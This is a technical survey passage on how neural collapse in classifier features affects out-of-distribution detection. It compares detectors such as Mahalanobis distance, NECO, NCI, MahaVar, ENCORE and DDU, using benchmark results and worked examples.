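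Some evidence suggests that training can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. *NECO* (2023) reports that their features become more nearly perpendicular to the simplex arrangement as training advances. In the confidence formula, a feature vector exactly perpendicular to every class direction has c = 0, so its confidence is 1/K.

### More collapsed layers detect better and transfer worse

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared collapse with performance across the layers of a single network, which collapse to different degrees. They trained VGG17, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes and tested each layer on four unfamiliar datasets. They measured detection with a score computed from the logits, and transfer by training a small classifier on the layer's features to recognise the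 new dataset's own classes.

The more collapsed a layer was, the better it detected unfamiliar inputs (a correlation of 0.77) and the worse it transferred to new tasks (−0.60). Both results make sense if collapse removes differences within a class, since a new task may depend on those differences.

The correlations do not establish that collapse is the cause, because depth could account for part of them. Later layers are usually more collapsed, and depth itself improved detection in the small networks that Pearce and colleagues trained.

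### Controlling collapse layer by layer

Harun and colleagues then built networks that keep collapse low in the encoder, the main body of the network, and high in a two-layer projector between the encoder and the head. They used the encoder's features for transfer and the projector's for detection.

To keep the encoder's features apart, they add a penalty to the loss. Each feature vector is first scaled to length 1, giving uₙ for example n in a batch of N. The penalty is

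−(1/N) Σₙ log minⱼ ‖uₙ − uⱼ‖

where the minimum runs over the other examples in the batch. If two feature vectors coincide, the distance is zero and the penalty is infinite. The formula comes from an estimate of entropy, which falls without limit as each class shrinks to a point. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation in the encoder with group normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in a batch.

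To encourage collapse in the projector, they froze its weights in a simplex arrangement, scaled its output to length 1 and trained with label smoothing. A square simplex weight matrix subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate and rescales the result. This removes only one direction, so the frozen weights do not compress the classes on their own.

The table gives averages over eight unfamiliar datasets. Lower values are better in the last two columns, and a lower within-class measure means stronger collapse. The third column again uses a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

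| Network and layer | Within-class measure | Unfamiliar images accepted | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

The method improved both detection and transfer compared with ordinary networks. For VGG17, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar fell from 94.9% to 65.1%, and transfer error fell from 49.5% to 41.9%. Error on the familiar classes rose by less than one percentage point in all three networks.

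The gain in detection is large partly because the ordinary networks performed so poorly. At this threshold, random guessing would accept 95% of unfamiliar images. The ordinary VGG17 did no better, and the ordinary ResNet18 did slightly worse, accepting 97.4%. The improved networks still accepted about two-thirds or more of unfamiliar images.

Some comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of collapse. Replacing a trainable projector with the frozen one lowered the within-class measure from 0.50 to 0.39 and the share accepted from 74.0% to 65.1%. Scaling the projector's output to length 1 lowered the measure from 0.58 to 0.39 and the share from 68.9% to 65.1%.

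Other comparisons break the pattern:

- A projector with one frozen layer had a within-class measure of 0.375, slightly lower than the 0.393 of the two-layer version, but accepted 87.4% of unfamiliar images.
- A wider projector had the lowest measure, 0.320, and accepted 69.7%.
- In ViT-Tiny, the full method raised the measure from 2.47 to 2.75 compared with the ordinary network, yet the share accepted fell from 90.2% to 83.2%.

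The design of the projector therefore affects detection in ways that the tightness of the classes does not capture.

### L2 normalisation and faster collapse

L2 normalisation divides each feature vector by its own length before the head uses it:

h → h/‖h‖

L2 normalisation gives every feature vector length 1 from the first step of training, so the network can separate classes only by direction. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) found in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization* that this makes collapse much faster. By nearly every measure, networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs with normalisation had collapsed more than networks trained for 350 epochs without it.

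Their detector, like the feature-based one of Pearce and colleagues, is a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training features, with one Gaussian per class. With SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar data, ResNet18 networks trained for 60 epochs with normalisation had a higher average AUROC than those trained for 350 epochs without it. The worst of 15 runs improved by 4.7 percentage points, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 points lower.

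These results link normalisation to both collapse and detection, but they do not show whether collapse itself affects detection, because normalisation changes more than the speed of collapse. Haas and colleagues therefore studied collapse directly, first with a correlation and then with an intervention.

To measure the correlation, they followed 15 ResNet18 networks without normalisation through 350 epochs. AUROC rose as the angles between class means became more equal, with a correlation of −0.894 between AUROC and the remaining inequality. However, almost everything about a network improves early in training, so this correlation mostly reflects the difference between barely trained and well-trained networks. An earlier version of the work, *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), reports that the correlation disappears between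 epochs 150 and 350.

### Training directly for collapse

The intervention started from the same 15 networks at epoch 50. One copy of each network continued training with cross-entropy, while the other switched to a loss made only of collapse measures, such as the within-class measure and the inequality of the angles.

After two epochs, AUROC had risen by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the networks trained for collapse, compared with 0.8 points in the control group. The control group gained at most 1.7 points over the full 20 epochs. This comparison is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation, since both groups began with identical weights. The test is imperfect because, according to the earlier version, the collapse-trained networks also used larger batches.

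The benefit did not last, and after seven epochs nearly all the networks trained for collapse were performing below their own peak. To find out why, Haas and colleagues ranked the test images by how familiar they seemed and counted the SVHN images in the top 10,000, a cutoff equal to the number of CIFAR-10 test images. The count fell at first and then rose by more than 500 within 20 epochs. Features were still tightening during this rise, so the researchers conclude that unfamiliar images were collapsing onto the class means along with familiar ones. In terms of the earlier calculation, δ had begun to shrink faster than σ.

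Ordinary training reached this stage much more slowly. With cross-entropy and normalisation, 90 extra epochs added an average of 54 such mistakes. Without normalisation, training from epoch 350 to 500 added at most 20 on average. But when Haas and colleagues trained normalised networks for the full 350 epochs, AUROC fell by a few percentage points while accuracy rose slightly, so choosing the training length by accuracy alone can make detection worse.

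The amount of collapse did not predict which network would have the highest peak AUROC either. The best results occurred within a similar range of collapse, but no value in that range was reliably best.

### Why later papers disagree about this experiment

Later papers cite the 2023 work for opposite conclusions. *NECO* and Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes it as showing that representations close to collapse make detection worse, and that L2 normalisation partly corrects this.

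The first description is closer to the main result, although it leaves out the decline after too much training for collapse. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding that normalisation speeds up collapse, and fits a follow-up by the same researchers much better.

The follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), studies the length of the feature vector. Collapse under ordinary cross-entropy pushes all feature vectors towards the same length, so length reveals little about an individual image. With normalisation, the head receives only vectors of a fixed length, so the original length can vary without affecting the loss.

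The original length tends to grow during training for a geometric reason. Multiplying h by a positive number does not change h/‖h‖, so it does not change the loss, and the gradient must be perpendicular to h. If h moves a distance e at a right angle to itself, its new length is

√(‖h‖² + e²)

A vector of length 1 that takes 100 such steps of length 0.1 grows to √2, or about 1.41. Haas and colleagues suggest that images with common features receive larger updates and so end up with longer vectors, which makes length a measure of familiarity. The argument is approximate because all images share the same weights, so an update made for one image can lengthen or shorten the vector of another.

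A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, with the length of the feature vector before normalisation as the score, detected SVHN with an AUROC of 97.4% and CIFAR-100 with 88.7%. Normalisation helps here because it preserves information that ordinary collapse would remove. Haas and colleagues note that the method does not need collapse to work, and that the connection to collapse in their earlier study was not clear.

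*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* describes a related problem, in which normalising the logits instead of the features during training can cause the features to collapse. It finds that adding a loss term sensitive to distances between features improves both detection and calibration.

### Directions that training discards

The 2023 experiments also showed that nearly all the variation in the training features lay in ten of the 512 directions in feature space. The SVHN images varied noticeably more than the training images in the other 502, so those directions held information that could help distinguish unfamiliar images. The ten logits mostly lack this information, and fitting the Gaussians to them gave worse detection in every case.

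A network can lose these directions altogether when its training images all look alike in some respect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* calls such data single-domain. In a collection of microscope slides, for example, every image has the same kind of staining and texture, whatever its class. These shared properties would distinguish a slide from a satellite photograph, but not one type of tissue from another.

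A linear model shows how training can remove them:

1. Let each input be x = ya + s, where y is the label (1 or −1), a is a fixed direction that carries the label, and s is variation unrelated to it. The features are h = Ax, and weight decay penalises large entries in A.
2. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without helping classification. The best A can therefore ignore all of those directions.
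3. Now add an unfamiliar change v, perpendicular to a, to a training input. The new features are A(x + v) = Ax + Av = Ax, since Av = 0.

The changed input has exactly the same features as the original, however large v is. No detector that reads h can notice the change.

In a deep network the loss is rarely so complete. Each feature vector h is the sum of a part inside the subspace that separates the classes and an orthogonal remainder q. The squared distance between two feature vectors is their squared distance inside the subspace plus ‖q − q′‖², and this last term is at most 2‖q‖² + 2‖q′‖². If the remainders are small for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, they add little to the distance, so an unfamiliar input whose features are close to a familiar input's inside the subspace will also be close overall.

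*Beyond the Class Subspace* measured how far this goes with eight single-domain datasets and a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features. One measure was the effective rank,

exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

where qᵢ here is the share of the variance along principal direction i. Variance spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. For six classes of colon tissue, the effective rank was 5.2, and only 0.9% of the variance lay within classes. Six of the eight datasets had an effective rank close to the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks, with an effective rank of 308 for five classes, and of waste, with 79 for six. Images within a class vary much more in these two collections.

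Even in the six most compressed cases, unfamiliar images had larger remainders than familiar ones in 28 of 30 tests, so the signal is weak but usually present. A detector can amplify it by dividing by the small variance of familiar images in those directions. The Mahalanobis detector does this, which may explain why it made fewer mistakes than most others. With thresholds set to catch 95% of images from other domains, it wrongly flagged 25.6% of familiar images on average, compared with 51.3% for softmax confidence.

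### Putting the directions back

*Beyond the Class Subspace* also tests training the network to predict both the class and part of the features from the pretrained model DINOv2. This part excludes the directions that separate the class means, so it mainly describes style, texture and other variation. After training, only the ordinary classifier remains.

The effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 for yoga poses. For images from other domains, the false alarm rate fell from 25.6% to 13.9% with the Mahalanobis detector and from 51.3% to 42.2% with softmax confidence. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved on seven of the eight datasets, but fell by 4.1 percentage points on yoga poses.

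This experiment changes the amount of collapse, but it also has the network learn from a much more broadly trained model. When the network being trained was itself a DINOv2 model, the detector's false-alarm rate fell only slightly, from 22.3% to 21.5%, so the new information seems to matter, not just the higher rank.

Comparisons between datasets are also evidence against a simple link between compression and detection failure. The ordinary ResNet-50 had at most 2% of its variance within classes on both colon tissue and food photographs. Yet the Mahalanobis detector's false-alarm rate on images from other domains was 12.7% for colon tissue and 52.2% for food. The datasets differ in size, number of classes and difficulty, any of which could outweigh the effect of collapse.

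Retaining more variation helps with some kinds of unfamiliar input but not others. The original DINOv2 features, without any training on the eight datasets, gave a false-alarm rate of 1.1% for images from other domains. For new classes within the same domain, such as an unseen type of tissue, the rate was 81.2%, worse than the ordinary ResNet-50's 70.1%. Class training encourages the fine distinctions needed to notice a new tissue type, but discards the properties needed to notice a satellite photograph. The ResNet-50 trained with DINOv2's help improved on both, but its rate for new classes was still 59.1%.

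### Choosing a detector from collapse measurements

If collapse changes where the useful information lies, the best detector should change too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this with 20 scoring methods, including some that use logits and others that use features. The networks were VGG-13, trained from scratch with three methods, and a pretrained vision transformer. The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 with different labels, and a smaller version of ImageNet. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their similarity to the familiar data in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space.

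Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier described each network with eight collapse measurements. Across all pairs of networks, they then correlated the difference in these measurements with the difference in detector rankings. The correlations were 0.64, 0.68 and 0.31 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.59 for the transformer, so detectors tend to rank similarly on networks with similar geometry. These correlations do not establish causation, as the researchers note, and they do not show whether more collapse makes detection better or worse overall.

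Detectors based on class means or class boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, especially when the head's weights also aligned with the class means. In less collapsed networks, detectors based on gradients or on reconstructing the features were more competitive.

In a May 2026 revision, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the measurements to choose detectors for a new network. For each detector, they trained a logistic regression on the VGG-13 results to predict whether that detector would be among the best. They then applied these predictions to ResNet-18 networks and measured regret, the difference in error score between the best detector on the predicted shortlist and the best of all the detectors. The error score is averaged over all possible thresholds.

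| Unfamiliar data | Regret of the shortlist | Regret of the best fixed detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.02 | 2.07 | 51% |
| Middle | 1.18 | 3.52 | 67% |
| Far | 0.39 | 2.40 | 84% |

The comparison favours the shortlist, which contained between 4.2 and 6.5 detectors on average and was scored by its best member. Suppose 20 detectors have regrets of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19. A detector chosen at random has an average regret of 9.5, while the best of five random choices averages 2.5, a reduction of 74% without using any information about the detectors. The fixed detector in the table was a strong choice, not a random one, so some of the reported benefit is probably real. Comparing the predicted shortlist with other shortlists of the same size would show how much of it is.

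A user would also have to choose one detector from the shortlist or combine several. The method needs no unfamiliar examples for the new network, but the user must know whether the unfamiliar inputs will be near, middle or far. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier restricted the choice to detectors that use the logits, the predictions did worse than a fixed detector on far data, with a regret of 4.99 against 3.77. They tested only one transfer between architectures, from one convolutional network to another.

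In the same work, removing the lowest-variance directions from VGG-13's features improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 of 64 comparisons, although the detector was still not in the best group. Low-variance directions can therefore contain both the signal that *Beyond the Class Subspace* tries to restore and noise that worsens detection. Whether to keep them depends on the network and on the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

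## How do detectors use collapsed features, and when do they fail?

Neural collapse places the features of familiar inputs close to a class mean and inside the subspace that the class means span. Detectors check how well an input's features fit this pattern. The network does not have to be fully collapsed for this to work. Detectors fail when an unfamiliar input's features also fit the pattern. If those features equal a familiar input's, no rule based on last-layer features can tell the two inputs apart.

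### Confidence and distance to the class means

The baseline detector scores an input by its softmax confidence, maxₖ pₖ. The network already computes this number, so the detector costs nothing extra.

Li, Lu and colleagues found that confidence-based detection can fail almost completely on text. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 96.3% accuracy. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, confidence-based detectors also accepted over 95% of pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, and over 92% from a third, QNLI. Random guessing would accept 95%. High confidence on SNLI may be justified because it has the same three labels, but QNLI is a different task that pairs questions with possible answers.

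The Mahalanobis detector uses distance in feature space. It computes each class mean μₖ and the within-class covariance Σ_W from the training features, then measures

dₖ = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

The score is the smallest dₖ, and a large score marks the input as unfamiliar. The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary less. A displacement of 0.5 adds 25 to dₖ in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1.

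Under complete collapse, Σ_W is zero and has no inverse. A common fix is to replace Σ_W with Σ_W + λI, where λ is a small positive number. *Beyond the Class Subspace* points out that this multiplies any squared displacement by at most 1/λ, so the detector can still miss a very small displacement.

Modeling the familiar features more accurately does not always improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then blended the measured covariances with the identity matrix. Blending worsened the fit to the familiar features but steadily improved detection.

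### NECO

*NECO* measures how much of a feature vector's length lies in the main subspace of the training features:

NECO(x) = ‖Ph‖/‖h‖

P projects h onto the subspace in which the training features vary most. A feature vector inside this subspace scores 1, and one perpendicular to it scores 0. For vision transformers, the method also multiplies the score by the largest logit.

NECO assumes that unfamiliar features are perpendicular to the class means. The supporting experiments, on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, measured only the average feature vector of the unfamiliar images, and the accompanying theorem also covers only this average. The average can be perpendicular to the class means even when individual features are not. For example, if a class mean points along the first axis, the unfamiliar features (5, 1) and (−5, 1) average to (0, 1), which is perpendicular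 to it, but each has a NECO score of 0.98.

### Alignment and length

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the head's weights as well. Under collapse, a familiar feature vector measured from the centre g points along the weight vector of its class. Their detector, NCI, therefore scores an input with predicted class k by

cos(wₖ, h − g) ‖wₖ‖ + α‖h‖₁

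where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. NCI assumes that unfamiliar features point away from the weight vector or are short. Liu and Qin's reasoning is that training pushes familiar features outwards to form the simplex arrangement, while nothing pushes unfamiliar ones. They choose α with images of random noise, so the method needs no real unfamiliar images.

The alignment appears early in training. After 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, NCI detected SVHN house numbers as unfamiliar inputs to a ResNet-18 with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence.

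### MahaVar

An input at one class mean is far from all the others, so its distances to the K means vary widely. *MahaVar* adds this variation to the Mahalanobis score, after scaling every feature vector to length 1:

score = −minₖ dₖ + α Varₖ(dₖ)

High scores indicate familiar inputs. The theory behind the variance term uses ordinary distances and assumes that unfamiliar features are nearly perpendicular to every class mean. If the familiar features have collapsed completely, they are guaranteed to have higher variance than unfamiliar features whose cosine with every class mean is between −1/√(K − 1) and 1/√(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, this allows angles between 70.5 and 109.5 degrees. For 1,000 classes, the range is only 88.2 to 91.8 degrees, so the condition is much harder to meet.

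In this idealised setting, the variance term contains the same information as NECO. Let u be the feature vector measured from g and scaled to length 1, and let the class means also have length 1. Then dₖ = 2 − 2mₖ · u. The products mₖ · u average zero, and their squares average ‖Pu‖²/(K − 1), so

Varₖ(dₖ) = 4‖Pu‖²/(K − 1)

The variance of the squared distances from u to the class means equals the square of u's NECO score, times a constant. It depends on how much of u is in the subspace, but not on where u points within it. With three classes, a feature vector at a class mean has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3, and one midway between two classes has 1, 1 and 4, but the variance is 2 in both cases. This may help explain why the variance term alone had an AUROC of only 59.9% on ImageNet.

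### ENCORE

*ENCORE*, another 2026 method, combines direction and subspace. It replaces the logits with scaled cosines and then adds up their exponentials:

κ = exp(λ‖Ph‖/‖h‖)
zₖ = κ cos(wₖ, h)
score = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The constant λ sets how much the score increases for features inside the subspace. Using cosines removes the effect of feature length. Long feature vectors can make ordinary logits large for an unfamiliar input.

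ENCORE assumes that an unfamiliar feature vector is at about 90 degrees to every weight vector, so that all its cosines equal some small number ε. Its score is then κε + log K. A familiar input at an angle θ to its own weight vector scores at least κ cos θ, so with the same κ its lead is at least

κ(cos θ − ε) − log K

With ten classes, cos θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the lead is certain to be positive once κ exceeds about 2.9. The *Supplementary materials for ENCORE* give a similar expression as an upper limit on the lead, but dropping the other classes' positive terms gives a lower limit, which is needed to show that the lead is positive. According to a conference presentation of *ENCORE*, the result depends on how well the network agrees with neural collapse theory.

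### Three classes, three rules

A small example shows how these rules can disagree. Place three class means at equal angles in a plane, and add a third feature coordinate perpendicular to it:

m₁ = (1, 0, 0)
m₂ = (−0.5, 0.866, 0)
m₃ = (−0.5, −0.866, 0)

Let g be the origin and each weight vector be 5mₖ. Suppose each class's features have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the two directions of the plane and 0.1 in the third. The table gives scores for one familiar feature vector and two unfamiliar ones.

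| | Familiar (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | Unfamiliar (1, 0, 1) | Unfamiliar (0.3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.826 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3 | 100 | 12.25 |
| NECO | 0.993 | 0.707 | 1 |

Softmax confidence ranks (1, 0, 1) as more familiar than the real familiar input because the head does not use the third coordinate. NECO ranks (1, 0, 1) correctly but ranks (0.3, 0, 0) too high, because that input lies exactly in the plane despite being short. NCI's alignment term also ranks (0.3, 0, 0) too high, but its length term corrects this if α is large enough. With α = 0.5, the familiar input has the highest NCI score at 5.37, compared with 5.15 for (0.3, 0, 0) and 4.54 for (1, 0, 1).

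Mahalanobis distance classifies both inputs correctly here, but only because the displacements are large. An unfamiliar input with feature vector (1, 0, 0.1) would have a distance of 1 and look more familiar than the familiar input.

### Benchmark results

The table gives average AUROCs over several unfamiliar datasets. The last column shows the best competing detector in the same comparison.

| Detector | Familiar data and network | Detector's AUROC | Softmax confidence | Best competitor |
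|---|---|---|---|---|
| NECO | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.3% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| NECO | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 94.1% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| NECO | ImageNet, SwinV2 | 80.6% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| NCI | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| NCI | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 88.6% | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| MahaVar | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 83.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| MahaVar | ImageNet, three networks | 88.6% | 80.8% | 87.8% |
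| ENCORE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, near | 91.2% | 87.7% | 90.5% |
| ENCORE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, far | 94.6% | 91.0% | 94.1% |
| ENCORE | ImageNet, ConvNeXt, near | 77.7% | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| ENCORE | ImageNet, ConvNeXt, far | 90.7% | 83.1% | 92.2% |

All four detectors beat softmax confidence on average, by between 0.1 and 7.9 points. They beat the best competitor by at most about a point, and they lost to it in five of the eleven rows. NECO did worse than softmax confidence in one pairing, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data (70.3% against 75.4%).

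The ranking of detectors depends on the network. SCALE, which enlarges feature values before computing the logits, was the best competitor to NCI on ResNet-50. In *MahaVar*'s tests, SCALE's AUROC dropped to 63.6% on Swin-B and 68.6% on ViT-B, both transformers. MahaVar's advantage over the Mahalanobis detector with length scaling was 1.2 points on both ResNet-50 and Swin-B but 0.3 on ViT-B, whose 768 features are too few to form a full simplex for 1,000 classes.

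In NCI's results, the useful part of the geometry also varied by dataset. The length term raised the AUROC from 84.4% to 88.6% on ImageNet but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the same six unfamiliar datasets, Liu and Qin report an AUROC of 69.4% for the Mahalanobis detector, while *MahaVar* reports 88.1%. Implementation details can therefore matter more than the differences between the best detectors.

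### Where unfamiliar features fall

NECO, MahaVar and ENCORE all work best when unfamiliar features are perpendicular to the class means, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. *MahaVar* reports that familiar features had, on average, a larger share of their squared length in the class-mean subspace than unfamiliar ones in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes. The features of an individual unfamiliar input can still lie mostly inside that subspace.

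In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) plotted features from a CIFAR-10 network that had also been trained to give uncertain predictions on a set of unrelated images, a method called outlier exposure. The features of SVHN images, which were not used in training, lay in almost the same subspace as those of CIFAR-10 images.

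They address this by training the network to make the assumption true. They add a loss on the unrelated images, the average of |cos(wₖ, h)| over the classes, which is zero when h is perpendicular to every weight vector. On CIFAR-100, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the resulting detector accepted 29.6% of unfamiliar ones, 8.2 percentage points fewer than with outlier exposure alone.

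This approach needs suitable unrelated images. Outlier exposure can also lower a network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, by over 10% for a CIFAR-10 network that Li, Lu and colleagues tested.

### When the features are identical

A detector that uses only last-layer features computes its score as some function r of h. If an unfamiliar input x′ has exactly the same features as a familiar input x, so that h(x′) = h(x), the detector gives both the same score, whatever r is. In the three-class example, an unfamiliar input with the features (1, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.999, a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and a NECO score of 1. All three rules rank it as more familiar than the familiar input in the table.

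The limit can be expressed as an AUROC. Suppose that a share q of unfamiliar inputs have features distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs, and that a detector separates the rest perfectly. It ranks the matching inputs no better than chance, so

best possible AUROC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

For q = 0.2, this is 90%. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would then accept 19% of unfamiliar ones.

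The one-input network with h = |x| − 1 gives the input −2 the feature 1, which is A's class mean, even though A's only training example is at 2. A rule based on distance to the class means therefore misses it. The network with h = x − 1 gives −2 the feature −3, which is 2 units from the nearest class mean, B's, so the same rule can flag it.

When two regions share a class mean, a detector fails only if one of them contains unfamiliar inputs. If A also had training examples around −2, the detector would be right to accept inputs there.

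Feature vectors that nearly match cause almost the same difficulty, because if two vectors are a distance e apart, their distances to the nearest training example differ by at most e. On the single-domain datasets of *Beyond the Class Subspace*, NCI wrongly flagged 44.8% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of images from other domains, a rate between those of softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance. When the unfamiliar images were new classes from the same domain, all eight detectors tested on the ordinary ResNet-50 wrongly flagged at least 70% of familiar images.

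Combining scores from the same layer cannot overcome the limit. Li, Lu and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. This helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or on ImageNet-OOD.

### Nearest neighbours and several centres

Detectors can also fail because they assume one centre per class, a problem that is easier to fix. Suppose a class consists of two equal-sized groups on a line, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The class mean is 0 and the variance is 1.01. A familiar input at 1 then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99, while an unfamiliar input at 0 has a distance of zero, so the detector wrongly ranks the unfamiliar input as the more familiar of the two.

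A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance from h to its k-th nearest training feature, without using class means. The familiar input at 1 has many close neighbours, while the input at 0 has none. In Liu and Qin's tests, this detector had the highest average AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 92.2%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it reached 82.6%, compared with 88.6% for NCI. Adding NCI's length term raised the detector's ImageNet score by about 4 points.

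The method needs space to store training features and time to search them. Keeping 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at standard precision. Liu and Qin report that the method takes 1.95 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.53 for softmax confidence, and 10.3 milliseconds on ImageNet, compared with 6.9.

Fitting several centres to each class needs much less storage than keeping every training example's features for a nearest-neighbour search, and PALM detected unfamiliar images better with several centres than with one. Neither approach can distinguish an unfamiliar input from a training example with exactly the same features. The input is at distance zero from its nearest neighbour, and it is as far from each centre as the training example is.

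### Earlier layers

Earlier layers may keep differences between inputs that the last layer has lost. The last layer cannot restore a difference lost earlier, because each layer computes its output from the previous one. In the network with h = |x| − 1, the hidden units still have different values for −2 and 2. A nearest-neighbour rule in the hidden layer measures a distance of 2 units from −2 to the nearest training example, at 0, although the last-layer feature of −2 equals a class mean.

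Earlier layers also contain much more variation unrelated to whether an input is familiar. One version of the Mahalanobis detector computes a distance in every layer and combines them with a logistic regression. The *Supplementary materials for ENCORE* note that fitting the regression requires examples of the unfamiliar data and must be repeated for each new kind.

Another detector, GRAM, uses correlations between the channels of a network's feature maps. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the same source reports an AUROC of 90.1% for GRAM on SVHN, but 52.3% on textures and an average of 52.4% on near unfamiliar images. Softmax confidence did better on all three tests, with 91.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%. Using more information is therefore not enough if the detector can't distinguish relevant differences from irrelevant ones. Harun and colleagues also found better detection in more collapsed layers,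 which tend to be later ones.

### Networks that keep distant inputs apart

Another approach is to stop the network from giving very different inputs the same features in the first place. One can require that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. This is a bi-Lipschitz constraint. The upper limit makes the features change smoothly, but does not keep inputs apart. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) points out that a function with the same output for every input satisfies it. The lower limit does the work. It rules out h = |x| − 1, which gives 2 and −2 the same feature, but allows h = x − 1.

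The lower limit on feature distance, L₁ times the input distance, conflicts with neural collapse. If two training images of the same class are 10 units apart and L₁ is 0.1, their features must be at least 1 unit apart, so the within-class covariance cannot reach zero.

Ordinary classifiers can't satisfy the lower limit for all inputs either. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that any continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 640 features gives some pairs of different inputs identical features. These methods can only make such matches less likely among the inputs that matter.

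Residual networks can encourage the constraint. A residual block adds a correction f(x) to its input x. If f changes by at most c times the change in its input, with c below 1, two inputs a distance D apart stay at least (1 − c)D apart after the block. The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, twelve blocks could shrink a distance to 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, times its original size.

Spectral normalisation can control c by rescaling each weight matrix according to the most it can stretch a vector. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as needing less computation than the main alternative, a penalty on how the features respond to small input changes. Other layers can undo this control. In trained ResNets, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found batch normalisation layers that could stretch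 differences by a factor of up to about 12.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) combined residual connections and spectral normalisation with a simple detector. After training, they fitted one Gaussian per class to the features and flagged inputs with low total density. The table compares DDU with the entropy of a single network's softmax output and the entropy of the averaged predictions of five networks. All three methods used a wide ResNet.

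| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Softmax entropy | DDU | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% |

DDU performed about as well as the five networks with roughly a fifth of the computation, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 matched that of an ordinary network. The comparison with softmax entropy changes both the network and the detector, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Pearce and colleagues gained a similar 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 by fitting Gaussians to the features of a ResNet18 without spectral normalisation.

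Feature density also helps distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on a version of MNIST that included digits with several plausible labels. Softmax entropy was high for these ambiguous digits and unpredictable for clothing images, so it could not separate the two. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but the densities overlapped in VGG-16 and LeNet, which have no residual connections.

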